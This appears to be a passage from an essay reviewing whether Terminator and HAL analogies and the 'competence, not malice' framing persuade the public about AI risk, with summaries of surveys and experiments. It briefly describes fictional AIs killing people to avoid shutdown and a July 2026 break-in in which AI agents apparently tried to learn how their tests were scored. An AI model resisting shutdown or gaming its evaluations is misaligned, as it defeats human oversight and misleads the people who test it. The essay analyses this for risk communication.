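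The films support skluug on the question of hatred. In the first, a character explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat" and decided to exterminate them. In the second, the people in charge try to pull the plug and Skynet "fights back". Neither explanation mentions hatred. The blog post *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019) reproduces Russell's summary of the Hollywood plot, in which a humanoid robot "becomes conscious and decides to hate humans". Skynet doesn't fit this well, since it is a computer network, though its killing machines are humanoid. LeCun and Zador, who were trying to discredit the comparison, described the films more accurately. They wrote that the computer in the usual plot "will do whatever it must to survive", which is not far from Russell's own argument.

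When Skynet becomes conscious, or at least "self aware", people panic and try to switch it off, and it attacks in response. Bengio and Elmoznino worry about the opposite reaction, that people will refuse to switch off a machine they think is conscious.

Skynet also differs from Russell's coffee machine, which protects itself in order to fetch coffee. The lines skluug quotes give no purpose for Skynet's survival, and skluug doesn't address this difference. If Skynet simply values its own survival, LeCun and Zador can fairly ask where that drive came from.

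HAL, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a closer match. Russell himself uses HAL to illustrate an objective that conflicts with human preferences, and he calls a machine with such an objective "exactly the plot" of the film. HAL kills four of the five astronauts on board "to prevent interference with its mission". Mind Matters (2026) reads the film in the same way: HAL is protecting secret orders, and the mission might fail if the crew shut it off. LeCun and Zador call the killings "an act of self-preservation", which is true but leaves out the mission. Russell also borrows from *Transcendence*, in which an uploaded mind copies itself onto millions of computers and quickly makes a lot of money on the stock market. He evidently doesn't object to explaining AI risk with films, even films about conscious machines, if the plot shows the right mechanism.

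The biggest error in both stories is about competence. The war against Skynet is broadly a fair fight, as skluug concedes, probably because there would be no film if people stood no chance. Russell says much the same about HAL, which loses to the last astronaut, "presumably to keep the plot interesting". A superintelligent HAL would have won. skluug concludes that the real risk is "worse than Terminator". This error is also a better reason to avoid the comparison than the supposed hatred, because to understand the risk in terms of competence, people have to imagine an opponent they couldn't beat, and these films show opponents they can.

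skluug also thinks that denying the likeness backfires. People find *Terminator* silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it. Someone who says that AI risk is nothing like the film, and then describes an AI exterminating humanity, will confuse the audience or seem evasive. This is convincing as far as it goes, but it supports explaining which parts of the film are right, and skluug's own slogan, "AI risk is like Terminator!", doesn't do that. skluug's evidence that films can help is weaker. The philosopher Toby Ord has said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* coincided with political support for defending the Earth against asteroids. But a comet had recently hit Jupiter and been in the news, so it is hard to know how much the films contributed.

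After the July 2026 break-in, the Associated Press story *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) repeatedly compared the event to the Terminator films. Kellman and Bahr reported that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July. They cautioned that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", but wrote that such films had foreseen technology that becomes "self-aware, strategic and highly problematic". The comparison conveys that an AI system did something its makers had not anticipated, but it gives the wrong reason. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their tests were scored, not to survive.

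The story then covers Israel's use of AI to suggest military targets and a remark by Cameron, the film's director, that weaponisation is the biggest danger. Russell separates military AI from the break-in because people choose to use weapons, whereas nobody chose the break-in. The Terminator reference covers both. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also warns that American defence officials who talk about Terminators may draw attention away from less dramatic uses of AI, such as data analysis and decision support.

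### Experiments on pictures and films

The few experiments on whether the films influence what people think about AI have found small effects or none, although everyone in this dispute assumes that they do.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons for a study published in 2018, which they describe in Good Authority. They tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's opinions. They also asked which science-fiction films and series people had seen, putting this question before the ones about weapons for half the sample and after them for the other half. Neither the label nor the question order had a significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so if they were asked about films first. An earlier poll by Carpenter found that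 support for a campaign against the weapons was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". Young and Carpenter conclude that people mostly fear the weapons themselves, though their experiment used words rather than pictures.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, did test pictures. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI with one of four texts: a sentence about its benefits, a sentence saying that it "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. Each person also saw one of four sets of images:

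- the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, a villainous AI from the Marvel films
- two real personal robots
- Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants
- no image

Participants then rated their support for developing, funding and not banning AI, on a scale from 0 to 4.

The pictures alone had no significant effect, accounting for about 0.2% of the variation in support. Their interaction with the text was also small, accounting for about 1%. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the virtual assistants with the sentence about benefits. These are the two most extreme of sixteen groups, and they differ in both text and picture, so the gap doesn't isolate the Terminator's effect. Showing people a picture once, briefly, is also a weak test of how an image they have seen for decades affects them.

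A whole film might have a larger effect, though not necessarily the one Russell fears. In an older experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and co-authors, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of humanoids afterward than people in a control group. A human appearance also doesn't always make a machine seem more threatening. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested different humanlike designs for an AI financial adviser on 1,256 people and found that seeming more human indirectly lowered the risk people perceived, by increasing their trust. A friendly adviser is very different from a Terminator, but the result suggests that "humanoid" and "evil" can have opposite effects on perceived risk.

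None of these experiments tests Russell's claim that Terminator pictures make a real technology look fictional and give people the wrong idea of why it is dangerous. He doesn't say that the pictures turn people against AI, and someone could hold that wrong idea and still give the same answer about funding or a ban. Researchers can measure such misunderstandings. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested written definitions and found that two reduced people's focus on AI as sentient. To test Russell's complaint, researchers would have to show people the same article with and without a Terminator picture, and ask whether the weapons already exist and whether they need to be conscious to kill.

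## Does the framing persuade?

Persuading people about AI risk can mean getting them to understand the claim, believe it, support a policy because of it, or act on it, for instance by signing a petition. An argument can achieve one of these without achieving the next. For example, someone can understand Hawking's ant analogy and still think no machine will ever be that competent.

To test the competence framing properly, researchers would give people the same account of an AI disaster and change only its cause. One group would read that the machine was very capable and had the wrong objective, another that it had become conscious, and a third that it hated people. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Researchers have mostly tested whole arguments or whole articles, so their results are only indirect evidence about the framing.

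### How Hawking's line was received

Hawking's answer on Reddit was easy to quote. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* printed the line about malice and competence in full, along with the ant example, and its headline kept both the ants and the threat of extinction. But the article also said that computers could become so competent that they "kill us by accident". This is only half right, because the disaster would be an accident for the people who built the machine but not for the machine itself, just as the flood in Hawking's example is not an accident for the engineer.

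The technology site eTeknix got Hawking's line backwards in the headline of Allen's article, *Professor Stephen Hawking is Scared of AI "Incompetence"*. Allen quoted Hawking correctly in the article, then concluded that we need to find a middle ground between "under- and over-competence".

We can't tell from two articles how often readers misunderstood Hawking, but the mistake is understandable. Competence is normally good, so a reader told that it is the danger may suspect an error. The danger also depends on the AI having the wrong objective, which Hawking mentioned only in his next sentence. People who quote Russell's slogan alone also leave out the objective.

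### The AI Impacts polls

The closest thing to a test of whether the competence framing persuades people is a set of polls that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in 2024. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

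One of the texts was "Competent non-aligned agents". Its summary in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* uses the competence framing but never mentions consciousness or malevolence.

AI Impacts had only recently changed the name. In June 2024, its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* still called the same argument "competent malign agents", although the argument required only that the systems' goals might tend to be bad. By September the title was *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*. The earlier use of "malign" is telling because AI Impacts knows the competence framing well and has a page devoted to Russell's statement of it. If it had polled people on both names, it would have come close to running the missing experiment.

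Before reading anything, people put the chance of catastrophe at 24% on average, with a median of 11%. In the main round, 20% of them raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. AI Impacts reports an average increase of "about 1.3%" for the ten real arguments, without stating whether it means percentage points. It probably does, because the answers were percentages, and an average of 24% would then rise to a little over 25%. If it means a relative increase, 24% would rise to 24.3%.

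The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand: people using AI to impose a future that others would find catastrophic, AI speeding up the development of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. "Competent non-aligned agents" ranked below these, alongside other arguments about dangerous new agents. An appeal to expert opinion did worst. A commenter suggested that this was because it cited a risk of about 5%, lower than many people's own estimates, which may have pulled those estimates down.

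It would be a mistake to read much into this ranking. If AI Impacts divided the texts evenly, only about 45 people read each one. With the overall rates of movement, that means about nine people going up and seven going down. Writing *u* for the share who go up, *d* for the share who go down and *n* for the number of readers, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is:

√[(*u* + *d* − (*u* − *d*)²) / *n*] = √[(0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05²) / 45] ≈ 0.09

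For a single argument, the five-point lead of "up" over "down" has a standard error of about nine points. Two arguments would have to differ by roughly 24 points on this measure for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Even for all 500 people together, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so it isn't certain that the arguments had any net effect.

AI Impacts also included a control text, which it introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which only argued that AI might contribute substantially to making music. The control ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, roughly where it should be, but third from the top of the eleven texts for being "compelling". People therefore didn't use that word to mean that the text gave them a reason to fear AI. One participant in the polls rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Some of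 the movement in estimates was imprecision, since people who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, probably because they couldn't find the same spot twice.

The most interesting result comes from the first and much smaller round, where AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates went up overall. People weren't randomly assigned to the rounds, so something else may have differed between them, but the split of 21 to 7 is large enough to take seriously. The counterarguments to the competence argument were mild: that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have goals that are bad for humans, and that the argument seems to apply to corporations as well, which have not destroyed us. Anyone who uses the competence framing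 in public will hear objections like these, so the poll without them overstates how persuasive the argument is.

AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy", which is fair. It asked people whether they understood the arguments but didn't report their answers, so the polls provide no evidence about understanding. They suggest that a short statement of the competence argument changes few minds, but they don't show whether it persuades more or fewer people than the alternatives.

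### Longer warnings

People who get more than a few sentences seem to change their views more, although the studies showing this often have weaker designs. In *Paper Summary*, a 2023 study by Existential Risk Observatory, 500 Americans and Dutch people each read an article or watched a video. One of the videos was a CNN report on Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group, and people who have just watched a warning may give a higher number because they can tell the researchers are looking for one.

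*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) has the same problem. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky explains the risk much as Russell does, and AI Impacts quotes him as saying "the danger is from competent AI". Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed the argument with Greg Kestin, who raised objections. Soares also took questions from the audience.

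About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. That jump overstates the effect, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

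The Harvard audience started at 50%, which is not typical. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and half of those present did not complete both surveys. So the result is encouraging about newcomers who are already interested, but it is very little evidence about anyone else. It is still useful because estimates went up even though Kestin raised counterarguments. Soares could reply to those, whereas nobody answered the counterarguments that people read in the AI Impacts poll.

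The best evidence on belief comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three randomized experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect is modest, but the evidence is clearer than that from either of the before-and-after surveys.

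Hoes and Gilardi mainly asked whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. This matters for the competence framing because it doesn't address most of those harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the results, which show no consistent distraction but don't rule out a small one. Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

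### Does the choice of words matter?

Someone who follows the competence framing strictly would avoid language that suggests a machine has a mind. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language affects how people see AI. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading seven or eight pages, participants answered questions, including whether people might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a reading test, which left 815 people.

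The wording made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control, and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the result on fear of losing control was also inconclusive. A separate group of 97 people read articles that explicitly warned of catastrophe, and afterwards had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text probably matters more than its style.

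This is some reassurance for writers who accidentally say that a model "wants" something. But the study doesn't test whether consciousness and malevolence are bad explanations, because neither version claimed that the machines were conscious or hostile. If readers respond to a text's substance rather than its wording, telling them that a machine hates them could have a large effect even though saying that it "thinks" does not. The study also covers a single sitting, and Hou and colleagues leave open that years of such language could have a cumulative effect.

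### Machine-learning researchers

Only one of these studies asked people to rate something Russell had written. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns gave eight introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers scored each piece on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", his 2014 reply to Lanier on Edge, came fifth.

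A series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first, and a talk on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came last. In their comments, the researchers often complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence. Russell is the right kind of author for this audience, but his reply is a short argument from principle with no experiments.

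Readers of the study soon pointed out that people can like a text without changing their minds. Steinhardt's posts contain little about existential risk, so they may have won partly by avoiding the part that researchers object to. Gates and Burns also presented the texts in a fixed order with the authors' names on them, and one of the eight, a talk by Gates, ranked second. The survey predates the experiments on emergent misalignment and the July 2026 break-in, and researchers who wanted evidence in 2022 might respond differently to Russell's argument if it came with those examples.

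### From concern to action

Most Americans no longer need persuading that AI is worrying. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five high-quality surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. He also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned.

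It's hard to credit any particular argument with the rise in public concern about AI. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. It was 52% again in June 2026, despite several years of prominent warnings about extinction. But Pew's question is about daily life, so it might not detect a change in people's fears about the distant future.

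The 73% in the Quinnipiac poll also comes from a question that mentions the threat, and people can say they're concerned about something when asked without having it on their minds. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, more than 90% didn't mention AI or robots. That survey was done in or before 2023, and opinion may have changed since.

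Beliefs about AI risk and support for policy can also respond to different things. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna, who posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The fearful article produced the largest increases in both people's sense of the risk and their support for a six-month pause in AI development. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

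The pattern for regulation was different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the hopeful one had the highest average, though the differences between the three were not significant. Support seemed to depend on whether people thought regulation would work. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so this finding is tentative and needs follow-up. If it holds, the competence framing is limited as advice, because it explains why a machine could be dangerous but not what a government could do about it.

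Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report the least encouraging evidence for campaigning on existential risk in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

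This method only ranks messages, so the one that comes last could still move many people on its own. Trippenbach and Scala also work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk and had already argued for focusing on everyday harms. Still, the result fits what Hoes and Gilardi found about which harms people consider likely. Three messages about extinction ranked below messages about jobs, which is a problem for the subject of the competence framing but not necessarily for its wording. A message about conscious or malevolent machines might have done even worse.

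Even the winning themes may not lead to action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the issue as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The survey measured what people said would move them. Johanna likewise asked whether people intended to read more or talk about AI risk, and those intentions rose slightly after both the fearful and the hopeful article. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants a petition for responsible AI development to sign, but their article reports only the effects on beliefs.
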